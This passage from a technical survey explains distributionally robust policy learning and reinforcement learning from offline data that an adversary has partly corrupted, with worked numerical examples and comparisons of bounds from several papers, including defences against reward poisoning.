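This falls as m rises, for any α. The policy with the highest ordinary success rate therefore also has the highest worst-case value, whatever the radius. If the safe action in the earlier example gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, instead of a certain 0.6, the robust learner would never prefer it to the risky one. The Michigan experiment avoided this problem only because its actions had different costs, so the rewards were not just 0 and 1.

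Separate balls only partly solve this. Within one context, a ball over binary rewards also leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, by the same formula. A ball over contexts matters only if the policy can't freely choose a different action for each context, because a policy that takes the best action in every context is best for every mix of contexts. A clinic that could treat young and old patients differently would give C to the young and D to the old, whatever the number of each. So with binary rewards and an unrestricted policy, neither the joint ball nor the separate balls change the optimal decision.

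The experiments in *Factored DRO* fit this account. They used simple linear policies, mostly binary or nearly binary rewards, and a reward radius of only 0.001, so nearly all of the protection came from the context ball. In one experiment, where two groups made up 70% and 30% of the training data but 15% and 85% of the test data, the separate balls beat an ordinary learner, POEM and the joint ball. The separate balls also did better on the Michigan data when Mu and colleagues trained on one city and tested on others, but the researchers had picked the cities for their large differences. In a simulation where training and test contexts were nearly the same, the separate balls did worse than a learner with no robustness. With continuous rewards, the joint ball also produced good policies, but the separate balls kept more value on the training distribution at the same test performance.

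### Drift in the rewards alone

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, assume that the contexts stay the same and put a ball of radius r around the reward distribution in each context. They argue that guarding against the worst-case context shift is rarely necessary, because the decision maker can usually observe the new contexts and correct for them. Changes in the rewards are much harder to predict.

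Every distribution this set allows also lies in the joint ball of radius r, so its worst-case value is at least as high as the joint ball's. But this value is harder to estimate because each context now has its own α, so the learner has to estimate α as a function of the context from limited data. Errors in that function would normally make the estimate of the policy's value converge more slowly.

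They avoid this with a doubly robust estimator. It splits the log into parts. One part estimates the logging probabilities and the dual parameters for each context. Another trains a regression ĝ(X) that predicts G, the quantity the dual formula averages, from the context. On the remaining records, the estimator takes the average of

ĝ(X) + weight × (G − ĝ(X))

The second term averages to zero if the regression is right, even when the weights are wrong, and it removes the regression's error if the weights are right. The result is therefore wrong only when both are wrong, and the size of its error depends on the product of the two errors. According to Wang, Ren and colleagues, Kallus and others published a doubly robust method for the joint ball in 2022. "Robust" here refers to errors in estimated quantities, and the method treats forged rewards like real ones. Forged rewards enter the regression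 through one part of the log and the second term through another, and they bias both in the same direction.

The learning algorithm fits the dual parameters once per action rather than once per policy, since a policy picks one action in each context. The algorithm allows continuous contexts and infinitely many policies. Its regret is of order κ/√n, without the logarithm in the *Factored DRO* bound, and a matching lower bound shows that this order is the best possible.

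In a simulation with 7,500 records and a radius of 0.05, the new method had a worst-case value of 0.227, compared with 0.055 for the joint-ball algorithm. Again, this measure is the quantity that the new method maximizes. When Wang, Ren and colleagues instead took the worst of 100 randomly shifted test sets, at a radius of 0.1, the scores were 0.208 and 0.188, and the new method's advantage fell from a factor of about four to 10%. With 19,500 records it was 7%. The new method also did better on data from a French experiment that assigned unemployed people to a public or a private counselling programme. The reward there was binary (a job within six months), so the gain must come from compromises between people that a simple policy treats alike, or from better estimation, and not from a different ranking of the programmes for a given person.

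### A radius that shrinks as 1/n

So far the radius r has stood for a future change, and someone has had to choose it. The same kind of ball can instead cover sampling error, in which case the number of records determines r. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Faury, Tanielian and colleagues, 2019) uses the ball this way. Counterfactual risk minimization means choosing a policy by its estimated performance on logs that another policy produced. A learner that compares many policies tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance, so the chosen policy usually performs worse than estimated. Policies that differ a lot from the logging policy are especially risky because their estimates depend on a few records with large weights.

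Let Z be the weighted cost of a record, where cost is the negative of reward, and let V be the variance of Z over the log. For a small radius, the worst-case cost in a KL ball is approximately the minimum over γ > 0 of

mean(Z) + γr + V/(2γ)

The minimum is at γ = √(V/(2r)), where the worst case is mean(Z) + √(2rV). If r shrinks as c/n, the extra term is √(2cV/n), which is a constant times the standard error of the estimate. POEM uses this penalty. Faury and colleagues show that the equivalence is exact for a χ²-divergence ball if the radius is small enough.

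For a conventional 95% interval, the penalty is 1.96 standard errors. Setting √(2rV) equal to 1.96√(V/n) gives r = 1.92/n, or about 0.0019 for 1,000 records. Faury and colleagues write 3.84/n, where 3.84 is the 95% point of the χ² distribution with one degree of freedom. This fits their χ² ball, for which the penalty is √(rV) rather than √(2rV).

This ball surrounds the logged records, including the actions, while the earlier balls surround only contexts and rewards, and this changes the worst-case value. Suppose the logging policy chose between the safe and the risky action by tossing a coin. Each record of the safe action then contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the estimate of that action's value, and each record of the risky action contributes zero. In a ball of radius 0.105 around the records, the worst case gives less weight to the records of the safe action, so an action that always gives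 a reward of 0.6 appears to be worth 0.33. This is wrong as an estimate of the action's value in a changed environment, and Blanchet, Si and colleagues note that an estimator of this form does not converge to the worst-case value over contexts and rewards. The lower value does make sense as an allowance for sampling error, because an estimate from few records with large weights is noisy even if the action's reward is constant.

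Faury and colleagues tested their method on four labelled datasets converted into logs. A weak classifier guessed the labels of each item, and the log recorded only how many guesses were wrong. On news articles, a KL version that updates γ during training made 0.78 errors per item, against 0.92 for POEM and 0.34 for a classifier trained on the full labels. It also beat POEM on two other datasets and did about equally well on the fourth. The differences shrank as the logs grew, which is expected in theory because all these penalties approach the same multiple of the standard error.

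### Confidence intervals for sequences of decisions

In problems with many steps, importance weights multiply. If a new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the logging policy to take each recorded action, a sequence of 100 steps has a weight of about 80 million, so a single sequence can dominate the estimate. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) avoids the product by estimating a single ratio τ(s, a) for each state and action, which is how often the new policy would visit the pair divided by how often the pair occurs in the log. The policy's value is then the average of τ(s, a) times the recorded reward.

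The learner finds τ from the Bellman constraints. How often a policy visits a pair must equal how often it starts there plus the discount factor γ times how often it arrives there from other pairs. Each pair has its own constraint, so in large problems *CoinDICE* enforces the constraints only for a set of features of the pairs. *CoinDICE* doesn't require the logging probabilities.

The uncertainty set contains every reweighting of the n logged transitions whose divergence from equal weights is at most ξ/n. Each reweighting describes a slightly different environment, and the constraints determine the policy's value in it. The lowest and highest of these values form a confidence interval. With ξ = 3.84, the interval contains the true value with a probability that approaches 95% as the log grows. The same ξ works for any number of constraints, whereas standard results would require a larger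 ξ and give a much wider interval.

Unlike the rectangular sets in the delivery-robot example, *CoinDICE* has a single budget for all changes, so a worse outcome on the towpath leaves less of the budget for the bridge. The reweighting also affects recorded rewards and starting states, which the dynamics sets left fixed. A pessimistic learner can choose the policy whose interval has the highest lower end.

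Dai and colleagues ran 200 trials for each setting to check how often the intervals contained the true value. On a two-action bandit, FrozenLake and a taxi game with 2,000 states, the intervals came close to the intended coverage and were narrower than those from older methods. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm controlled by a neural network, coverage fell short, which they attribute to difficulties with the optimization. The "true value" in that test was itself only the median estimate of many networks trained on the same kind of data. They also derived a bound for finite samples but found it too conservative, so they used the large-sample version in the experiments.

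### Forged records and the size of the ball

These guarantees all assume that the records are genuine. Suppose an adversary has added forged records that make up a fraction ε of the log. Recovering the clean data means deleting them and multiplying the weight of every genuine record by 1/(1 − ε). The KL distance from the log to the clean data is the logarithm of that factor, −log(1 − ε). With 5% forgeries, the distance is 0.051. A ball sized for sampling error has a radius of 0.0019 at 1,000 records, about 27 times too small to contain the clean data, and at 100,000 records it is about 2,700 times too small. The ball is large enough only if the log has 37 records or fewer.

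With a radius of 1.92/n, the set allows for deleting about 1.92/n of a log of n records, which is about 1.92 records regardless of the log's size. The set therefore allows for one forged record but not two.

More data can even turn a right decision into a wrong one. Suppose the risky action succeeds with probability 0.59, so the safe action, worth 0.6, is slightly better, and suppose forged successes make up 5% of the risky action's records. Its recorded success rate is then 0.95 × 0.59 + 0.05 = 0.61. With 1,000 records, the penalty is 0.030 and the lower bound is 0.58, so the learner correctly stays with the safe action. With 100,000 records, the penalty is 0.003 and the lower bound is 0.607, so the learner switches to the risky action. An interval from *CoinDICE* would also narrow around a false value.

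The learner could instead fix the radius at 0.051, which makes the ball large enough to contain the clean data. But a KL ball of that size is more pessimistic than it needs to be. Its penalty is about √(2rV), which grows with the square root of ε when r is close to ε, while forgeries that make up a fraction ε of the records can shift the average of rewards between 0 and 1 by at most ε. In the example, the worst case in the ball gives the risky action a value of 0.45. The worst case from the ten-rewards example, which deletes the best ε of the records, gives 0.59, the true value. With the KL ball, the learner chooses the risky action only if its recorded success rate is at least about 0.75, although at any rate above 0.62, 5% of forged successes can't be the only reason it looks better than the safe one.

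As with the ten logged rewards, the larger radius does harm if the adversary forges failures. Suppose the risky action succeeds with probability 0.76. A learner with a radius of 0.051 would choose this action from a large clean log. Forged failures in 5% of the records lower the recorded success rate to 0.722, so the same learner rejects the action and loses 0.16 per decision. With a radius that shrinks as 1/n, the learner would choose correctly once the log was long enough, unlike in the case of forged successes.

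An adversary can also remove genuine records. If it removes every record of some bad outcome, the clean data are at an infinite KL distance from the remaining data, so no ball of finite radius can include them.

Importance weights make the radius harder to choose, because a small fraction of the whole log can be a large fraction of the records for one action. In the Michigan experiment, each letter accounted for a ninth of the records. If an adversary had added forgeries that made up 5% of the log, all for the same letter, they would have been 32% of that letter's records. The estimate for a policy that sends everyone this letter uses only those records, whose KL distance from the clean ones is 0.39. A joint ball over contexts and rewards would need that radius, which is more than seven times the 0.051 calculated from the overall fraction.

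## A corrupted fraction of an offline dataset

As the Michigan letters showed, forgeries that make up 5% of a log can be a third of the records for one action. Zhang and colleagues build their theory of corrupted offline data around an adversary who exploits this. They prove that there is a minimum loss no learner can avoid, and give an algorithm that comes close to it when the log covers every situation well. They also show why, without such coverage, the learner has to know ε, the corrupted fraction.

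### An attack on the rarest pair

In their setting, an episode has H steps, and the expected reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Each clean record has a state and action drawn from a fixed distribution ν, and a reward and next state generated by the environment. The adversary then applies strong contamination, replacing up to εN of the N records.

The theory covers linear Markov decision processes. Each state-action pair has a known vector φ(s, a) of d features, and the expected reward and the probability of each next state are linear functions of that vector. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case with a separate feature for each pair, so d is the number of pairs.

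For any learning algorithm, there is an environment and an attack under which the learner loses value of order dHε with probability at least 1/4, and more data does not reduce this loss. The proof uses two environments that the adversary can make indistinguishable.

Suppose a log has 10,000 records of 20 pairs and ε is 0.01, so the adversary can change 100 records. The rarest pair, Y, has at most 500 records. In one world, another pair, X, gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and every other pair always gives 0. The second world is the same except that Y gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. If Y has 500 records, about 100 of them have a reward of 1 in the second world. About half of the time there are no more than 100, and the adversary can change them all to 0. The log then looks just like an uncorrupted log from the first world.

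A learner loses 0.1 per step if it repeats X when Y was the better pair, or repeats Y when Y was worthless. A learner that divides its time equally between them loses 0.05 per step, which is dε/4, in both worlds, and no policy does better in both. The factor H arises because the agent needs at most about half of the episode to reach the pair it wants and can then repeat it until the end.

The attack changes only rewards, and the adversary can plan it from ν without seeing the log. The bound also holds if the learner chooses ν before knowing anything about the environment. Once d reaches 1/ε, the unavoidable loss is of the same order as the largest possible reward, so with 1% corruption, a hundred features rule out any useful worst-case guarantee. By contrast, the error of a robust estimate of a single mean need not grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to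 the number of tasks, since the learner has to estimate a separate mean for every pair from one mixed log, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them.

### One budget, different radii

The same concentration determines how large a dynamics uncertainty set must be. If a pair has a share ν(s, a) of the records, the adversary can corrupt up to a fraction ε/ν(s, a) of them, or all of them if the share is no larger than ε. Let N(s, a) be the number of records for the pair in the altered log. A total variation ball of radius εN/N(s, a) around the observed next-state frequencies then contains the frequencies in the clean log. This holds whether the adversary changed, added or removed records for the pair, because each of these uses up the budget. The radius must be larger to allow for sampling error as well.

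Take the delivery robot, with a log of 4,000 records and ε = 0.03. The adversary controls 120 records.

| Action | Records | Largest fraction that 120 changes can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2,600 | 0.05 |
| Towpath | 1,200 | 0.10 |
| Hand over the parcel | 200 | 0.60 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the last column also limits the error in each average reward. A common radius of 0.03, the overall fraction, is too small for all three actions. A common radius of 0.60 is safe but far too large for the towpath. If nine in ten of the towpath's records lead to the depot, that radius lowers the worst-case probability of reaching it to 0.3, although 120 forgeries could make up at most a tenth of those records. A radius of εN/N(s, a) stays the same in a longer log with the same mix of actions, whereas the radius of Panaganti and colleagues shrinks as records accumulate.

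These radii still overstate the threat to a policy that passes through many pairs. The learner doesn't know which pairs the adversary corrupted, so each pair's radius must allow for all 120 forgeries. But a rectangular set combines the worst cases of all pairs, as if the adversary could make 120 forgeries at each one.

### Robust value iteration

Zhang and colleagues don't build a set of environments. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode and uses a robust regression to estimate the value of each action:

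1. Divide the records at random into H equal parts, one for each step.
2. Start at the last step, after which the value is zero.
3. For each record in that step's part, add the recorded reward to the estimated value of the recorded next state. This sum is the target.
4. Fit the targets as a linear function of the features, with a regression method that tolerates a fraction ε of arbitrary records.
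5. Subtract an amount Γ(s, a), which may be zero, and clip the result to the range that is possible in the remaining steps.
6. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, take that result as the state's value, and go back one step.

Since the environment is the same at every step, any record can be used for any step. The algorithm divides the records among the steps at random after the attack, so the adversary can't aim its forgeries at one step. The division also makes the value estimate for the next step independent of the records in the current regression. This improves the guarantee's dependence on d but adds a factor of H. In practice, the algorithm doesn't need the division.

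Forged next states, like forged rewards, affect the calculation through the target. A record that falsely lists a valuable next state can raise its target by almost H, far more than a forged reward between 0 and 1 could.

### When the log covers everything

Full coverage means the log contains information about every direction in the feature space. The coverage constant ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under ν, and it measures coverage in the direction the log covers least. In the tabular case, ξ is the probability of the rarest state-action pair under ν.

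With full coverage the algorithm can set Γ to zero. Its suboptimality then has one part that shrinks as 1/√N and another that remains however long the log is:

(σ + H)H²ε/ξ

σ measures the noise in the rewards. In the tabular case, ε/ξ is the largest fraction of any state-action pair's records that the adversary can corrupt. If ε is greater than ξ, the adversary can replace every record of the rarest pair, and the bound becomes useless. Since ξ cannot exceed 1/d, the remaining loss is at best of order H³dε when σ is no larger than H, which is a factor of H² above the unavoidable loss.

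The algorithm doesn't need to know ε or ξ here, as long as the regression method doesn't need ε. The loss goes to zero if the log is uncorrupted and is otherwise proportional to the corruption.

### When it covers only some policies

Most logs contain little or no data on some actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore also prove a guarantee that depends only on how well the log covers a comparison policy, which they measure with a coefficient κ. In the tabular case, κ is the ratio C that Panaganti and colleagues use, computed for the comparison policy and the clean data.

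The learner now has to subtract a positive Γ. Leaving out constants, some factors of d and the allowance for sampling error, the amount is

Γ(s, a) ≈ H√ε · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where Λ is the average of φφᵀ over the log plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, which itself depends on ε. The second root is large where the log has little information about the pair. In a table, Γ is about H√(ε/ν(s, a)).

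The square root of ε appears because, without full coverage, robust regression guarantees only that the squared error, averaged over the data, is of order ε. All of that error could fall on one pair that makes up a fraction ν of the data, where the squared error would be of order ε/ν and the error itself of order √(ε/ν).

If Γ is at least as large as the error everywhere, the loss compared with any policy is at most twice the sum of Γ along that policy's path. Pairs that the comparison policy avoids don't enter the sum, and their large penalties keep the learner away from them. With unlimited data, a loss of order H²d√(κε) remains, again for σ no larger than H. At ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, ten times ε, so this guarantee is still far from the lower bound.

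An earlier penalty from online learning is proportional to ε instead. In a table it equals Hε/ν(s, a), which is smaller than the √ε penalty whenever the pair's share of the data is above ε. With general features and poor coverage, however, it can grow without limit as the log gets longer. Zhang and colleagues simulated both penalties with a million records, three features and 1% corruption, gradually weakening the coverage of one feature direction. The ε penalty stayed close to the largest possible error while coverage was good, but rose steeply as coverage weakened. The √ε penalty was too large at first but stayed bounded, as did the largest possible error.

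### Two arms and an unknown ε

The penalty requires ε, or at least an upper bound on it, and neither can be determined from the log. In a one-step example, two actions, called arms, each give a reward of 1 or 0. Out of 1,000 records, 200 are for arm 1, with an average reward of 0.625, and 800 are for arm 2, with an average of 0.5. An adversary may have changed up to 50 records, so ε is 0.05.

If all 50 changes raised arm 1's rewards, they added 50/200 = 0.25 to its average, and its true mean is 0.375. If they all raised arm 2's rewards instead, they added only 50/800 = 0.0625, and its true mean is 0.4375. A cautious learner compares these two worst cases and picks arm 2, losing 0.125 in mean reward if nobody changed the data. A trusting learner picks arm 1 and loses the same amount if arm 1's true mean is 0.375. The 1,000 records are consistent with both untouched data and a true mean of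 0.375 for arm 1.

The trusting learner's loss grows as arm 1 appears in fewer records. In each row of the next table, the log has 1,000 records, arm 2 is worth 0.5, and the adversary changed 50 of arm 1's rewards from 0 to 1.

| Arm 1's share of the log | Its recorded mean | Its true mean | Loss from picking arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

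The log's coverage of arm 2, the right choice, improves down the table. Yet a learner whose loss goes to zero on long clean logs has to pick arm 1 every time, because the data may be clean. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a learner can lose at least 1/2, with a probability of at least 1/4, for any ε up to 1/2. The result with full coverage is consistent with this, because its bound contains ε/ξ, which is 0.25 in the first row and 1 in the last. A learner that doesn't know ε can't both learn the best policy from clean data and have a guarantee that depends only on how well the log covers a good policy.

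The learner's choice of arm therefore depends on the ε it assumes. With a penalty of ε/ν for each arm, the learner in the first row switches from arm 1 to arm 2 when it assumes an ε above 0.033. With a penalty of √(ε/ν), it already switches at 0.0125. But if 1.25% of the records were false, arm 1 would still be worth at least 0.5625, so the larger penalty makes the learner reject an arm that must be the better one.

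Knowing ε doesn't remove the ambiguity either. The adversary may have changed 50 of arm 1's ones to zeros, in which case arm 1's true mean is 0.875 and the cautious learner loses 0.375. A learner that wants to minimize its largest possible loss, rather than maximize its worst-case reward, should pick arm 1, where it can lose at most 0.125. Pessimism protects the learner against doing much worse than a well-covered policy, but offers little protection against missing a good action that the log covers poorly.

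### Weights that allow for total corruption

The loss of order √ε leaves room for improvement. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) obtain a corruption term proportional to the amount of corruption, and their method also covers nonlinear value functions. Their adversary acts during data collection. At each step, it sees the state and action and alters the reward and next state before the collector sees them, which may change the rest of the episode.

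Ye and colleagues measure the attack by its total size ζ rather than by the number of false records. At each step they measure how much the attack changes the expected reward plus the value of what follows, and ζ is the sum of these changes over all steps of n episodes. A thousand changes of 0.01 therefore count as much as ten changes of 1.

In ordinary least squares, the squared error summed over the records can grow in proportion to ζ, so the learner has to widen its confidence set by about √ζ. The remedy is to give less weight to records with high uncertainty. A record's uncertainty is how much two candidate value functions can differ there if they nearly agree on the rest of the data, and it is high where records are few. Records with uncertainty below a threshold α keep full weight, and above α the weight falls as the uncertainty rises. Because the uncertainties depend on the weights,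 the algorithm starts with equal weights and recalculates them until they settle. If α is inversely proportional to ζ, the confidence set can be almost as narrow as for clean data.

The weights depend only on states and actions, so they can't identify a false reward, and the method is not a form of trimming. In a table, all records of a state-action pair have the same weight, so the weights change the penalty but not the pair's average target. For a pair with m records, the usual penalty is proportional to 1/√m. With the weights, it becomes proportional to ζ/m for rare pairs, apart from small constants, where ζ is the total corruption. This is the radius from the robot's log, with ζ in place of the number of false records εN. When pairs share features, the weights also limit how far a few records of a rare pair can distort the estimates for other pairs.

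For linear problems with a well-explored dataset, where coverage is full and about as even as possible, the corruption adds a loss of order dζ/n. This loss goes to zero only if ζ grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If a fixed fraction ε of the steps is corrupted, ζ is about εnH, and the loss stays at order dHε. Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order as dζ/n, so the dependence on ζ cannot be improved in general. They limit the total reward of an episode to 1, whereas the earlier bounds allow up to H. If the dataset covers only the optimal policy, the loss is still proportional to ζ/n, but the coverage coefficient depends on the weights.

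The theory requires ζ as an input, but in experiments with neural networks the researchers tune α instead. They suggest setting α in proportion to 1/√n. Results from online learning support this choice for values of ζ up to about √n. That would allow a total corruption of about 100 in a log of 10,000 episodes, but it would not allow corruption to stay at a fixed percentage of the log as the log grows.

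### More features than records

All of these bounds grow with the number of features d, so they give no useful guarantee when there are more features than records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) considers problems where only s of the d features matter and the learner doesn't know which. The adversary may replace whole trajectories, up to a fraction ε of them.

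With full coverage, value iteration with a sparse robust regression still works. The remaining loss is of order H³s√ε/ξ, and d enters the bound only through a logarithm in the sampling error. When the data cover only the optimal policy, subtracting a penalty at each state-action pair is a problem. The learner doesn't know which features matter, so the penalty at each pair must be large enough for the least favourable group of 2s features. That group varies between pairs, although the true group is the same everywhere. In an example with random features, this mismatch adds enough to the bound to make it useless. The standard guarantee therefore fails, but the resulting policy could still be good.

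Tran and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing a policy before considering the worst case. Their method alternates between an actor, which holds the current policy, and a critic, which evaluates it. The critic searches all sparse value functions that fit the robust regressions within a certain radius and picks the one that gives the current policy the lowest value at the start of the episode. The actor then shifts towards actions with high values under this function. The worst case is a single value function for the whole policy, whereas a penalty for each pair combines worst cases that can't all be true together.

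The critic's radius depends on the corrupted fraction ε, so the learner has to know ε. The remaining loss is of order H³√(κsε) with a regression method that is too slow for large problems, and H³√(κs)ε^(1/4) with a fast one. For 1% corruption, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is about 0.32. Even with the fast regression method, nobody knows how to carry out the critic's search efficiently in general.

### Fresh data

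In the two-arm problem, an agent that can still interact with its environment can try each arm 500 times, which an offline learner cannot do. The adversary may again change 50 of the 1,000 records. If arm 1 is worth 0.375, these changes can make it appear to be worth at most 0.475, so the agent correctly prefers arm 2 without knowing ε. The adversary would need 63 changes to reverse the order. With 50 changes, it could still hide a difference smaller than 0.1, so some loss proportional to ε remains.

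*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies this setting for problems with many steps. The adversary knows the algorithm, watches every step, and may replace rewards and next states in up to a fraction ε of the episodes. The paper proves that a loss of order ε is unavoidable even with unlimited data. It also analyses natural policy gradient, a standard method. This method repeatedly runs the current policy, estimates the value of its actions by regression, and makes actions with high estimates more likely.

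If forged rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the standard method is already robust, with a remaining loss of order √ε. For forged rewards of any size, Zhang and colleagues add a filter that removes records with an unusually strong influence on the regression, which gives a loss of order ε^(1/4). Neither version needs to know ε, and neither bound grows directly with the number of features. But both assume that the agent can start its training episodes from a distribution that already covers what the optimal policy does. When the agent has to find such a distribution by exploring, the guarantee worsens to d²ε^(1/7), and the method's settings assume that ε is known. At 1% corruption, ε^(1/7) is about 0.52, so this guarantee is of little practical use. Collecting fresh data therefore removes the need to know ε only if the agent can reach the right states.

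Other online methods learn from a stream of data without choosing what to sample. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) let a fixed policy generate the stream. At each step, with probability ε and independently of everything else, the adversary can replace the reward, and the replacement can be arbitrarily large. The learner keeps all past rewards for each state-action pair and estimates their mean after trimming extreme values. If an estimate falls outside a plausible range, which narrows over time, the learner uses zero instead.

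This method needs an upper bound on ε and the share λ of the least-visited pair. Its action values keep an error of order √ε/(λ(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. Maity and Mitra also prove that an error of order √ε/(1 − γ) is unavoidable when the true rewards are noisy and may themselves take extreme values. If each pair's true reward is fixed, as in the example with ten logged rewards, the median of the pair's records equals that reward once there are enough records, so no error remains.

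*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) avoids the factor 1/λ. The learner updates its values only at the end of long batches, using a robust average over each batch instead of a single new record. The method also handles false next states. When only the rewards are false, its remaining error matches the lower bound. It requires the corruption probabilities for rewards and next states as inputs.

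| Setting | What the adversary changes | What the learner must know about the corruption or coverage | What remains with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, offline, full coverage | Any εN records | Nothing, if the regression needs nothing | H³ε/ξ |
| Zhang and colleagues, offline, partial coverage | Any εN records | ε | H²d√(κε) |
| Ye and colleagues, offline, full coverage | Rewards and next states, total size ζ | ζ | dζ/n |
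| Tran and colleagues, offline, partial coverage | Any εN trajectories | ε | H³√(κsε), or H³√(κs)ε^(1/4) with the fast regression |
| Zhang and colleagues, online | Rewards and next states in a fraction ε of episodes | A starting distribution with good coverage | Order √ε, or ε^(1/4) for unbounded forged rewards |
| Maity and Mitra, stream | Rewards, each with probability ε | A bound on ε, and λ | √ε/(λ(1 − γ)), in action values |
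| Maity and Mitra, stream in batches | Rewards and next states, each with its own probability | Both probabilities | √ε/(1 − γ) for false rewards alone, in action values |

The results for data streams avoid the offline lower bound because the adversary can alter only records chosen at random. Fresh data contributes little, since the agent has no control over what it samples. If the alterable records in the two-arm log had also been chosen at random, again with ε = 0.05, about 10 of arm 1's 200 records would be false, instead of up to 50. Sampling error aside, arm 1's recorded mean of 0.625 would then imply a true mean of at least 0.605, and arm 2's true mean could be no higher than 0.526. Arm 1 would be the right choice, even though it has only a fifth of the data. The overall fraction ε is therefore a reasonable radius for every pair when a sensor fails at random, but the learner needs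 the larger radius εN/N(s, a) against someone who can choose which records to alter.

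## Defences that assume a specified attacker

The defences in the last section assumed at most a limit on how much an adversary could change, so they had to allow for changes in any direction. A more detailed assumption about the attacker can shrink the uncertainty set. One defence assumes that the attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular policy and changes the rewards only as much as necessary. Certification assumes nothing about the attacker's aim, but assumes a limit on the number of trajectories (complete recorded episodes) that the attacker can alter. In both cases, the set contains every original dataset that such an attacker could have turned into the data the learner receives.

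### The smallest change that makes a policy best

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker with a target policy π†. The attacker knows the whole environment and may change any reward by any amount. The attacker replaces the true reward function R with R̂, the closest function in Euclidean distance under which π† scores higher than every other deterministic policy by at least a margin m. A policy's score is its total discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ. The learner knows the transition probabilities and sees R̂ for every state and action, so there is no sampling error.

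A learner that trusts R̂ adopts π†, as the attacker intended. But in finding the best policy under R̂, the learner also finds out what the attacker wanted, and it can reason backwards from there:

choose π to maximize the minimum score of π under R, over all R that the attacker would have turned into R̂

This defence considers the worst case over a set of reward functions instead of distributions. No radius limits the set, so it can be unbounded, but only in directions from which this attacker could have moved the reward function.

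Suppose a learner chooses once between actions A and B, whose true rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. The attacker wants A to appear better than B by a margin of m = 0.1. The smallest sufficient change raises A's reward by 0.35 and lowers B's by 0.35, so the learner sees 0.55 and 0.45. If the learner knows m, it can infer that the true rewards are 0.55 − α and 0.45 + α for some α ≥ 0.

| Policy | Poisoned score | True score | Worst case over the set |
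|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.55 | 0.20 | No lower limit |
| A or B by coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| Always B | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The two rewards have the same sum for every α, so choosing between A and B by coin toss earns 0.50 whatever the attacker did. Always choosing B would be better here, but it does worst at α = 0, where A already led by 0.1 and the attacker had no need to change the data. The defence therefore partly guards against the possibility that there was no attack.

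With many states, the learner looks for tied pairs. A pair (s, a) is tied if switching π† to action a in state s alone would lower its poisoned score by exactly m. An attacker who changes as little as possible stops at the margin, so only tied pairs can account for a change. Let ψ(π) list how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the possible true rewards are exactly

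R = R̂ + the sum over tied pairs of α(s, a) · [ψ(π† with a in s) − ψ(π†)], with every α(s, a) ≥ 0

A policy's true score is therefore its poisoned score plus a sum of terms α(s, a)Γ(s, a), where Γ(s, a) is the inner product of the policy's own visit frequencies with the bracket. If any Γ is negative, a large enough α makes the score arbitrarily low, so the defender maximizes the poisoned score subject to Γ ≥ 0 for every tied pair. The objective and the constraints are linear in the visit frequencies, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The resulting policy, which is often random like the coin toss, takes action a in state s with probability ψ(s, a) divided by the sum of ψ(s, a′) over all actions a′.

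Because the extra terms cannot be negative, the policy's true score is at least its poisoned score, which the learner can compute. How the policy compares with π† is less certain. If actions have no effect on which states come next, its loss relative to the best policy is at most the larger of D and

½ × (loss of π† + m) + D − m

where D is the poisoned score that the defence gives up. In the example, D is 0.05 and the loss of π† is 0.6, so the limit is 0.30, exactly what the coin toss loses. As actions affect the next states more, the factor ½ rises towards 1. The simplest condition for this bound is also strict. Changing one action of π† may alter the frequency of any state by no more than the square of the lowest frequency with which any policy visits any state. With ten states, that is at most 0.01.

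A weaker condition is that no Γ is lower for the defence policy than for π†, the policy the attacker wants the learner to adopt. If this condition fails for some tied pair, the defence policy does worse than π† under some true rewards consistent with R̂, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. The guarantee on the defence policy's absolute score still holds.

In a chain of four states that Banihashem and colleagues use as an illustration, the best policy scores 0.34, the target policy −0.42 and the defence 0.03. (Their caption attaches the −0.42 to the poisoned rewards, but only the true rewards fit the rest of the example.)

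### An unknown margin and a careless attacker

The learner will seldom know m, so Banihashem and colleagues let it assume an upper limit M. If an attacker poisoned the rewards and M is at least m, the smallest gap in R̂ is m, and the learner arrives at the same policy as if it had known m. If M is below m, only R̂ fits the assumption, and the learner adopts the target policy. In the example, the learner tosses its coin when M = 0.2, but picks A and loses 0.6 when M = 0.05.

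A large M does harm only when nobody attacked. Suppose that A is worth 0.55 and B 0.45. A learner with M = 0.2 tosses a coin and loses 0.05 on average, half the gap between the actions. In a two-action decision this loss is at most M/2, which is an argument for a large M. However, an attacker who expects the defence can aim for a margin above M, though this requires larger changes. Banihashem and colleagues leave the resulting game to future work.

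The assumption that the attacker makes a minimal change is equally important. If the attacker had raised A to 0.9 and changed nothing else, the coin toss would have a poisoned score of 0.85 and a true score of 0.50, so the poisoned score would not be a lower bound on the true one. The policy would be unharmed in this case because there are only two actions to mix. With more actions or states, the defence depends on recognizing tied pairs by their equal gaps, and small irregularities can hide those pairs.

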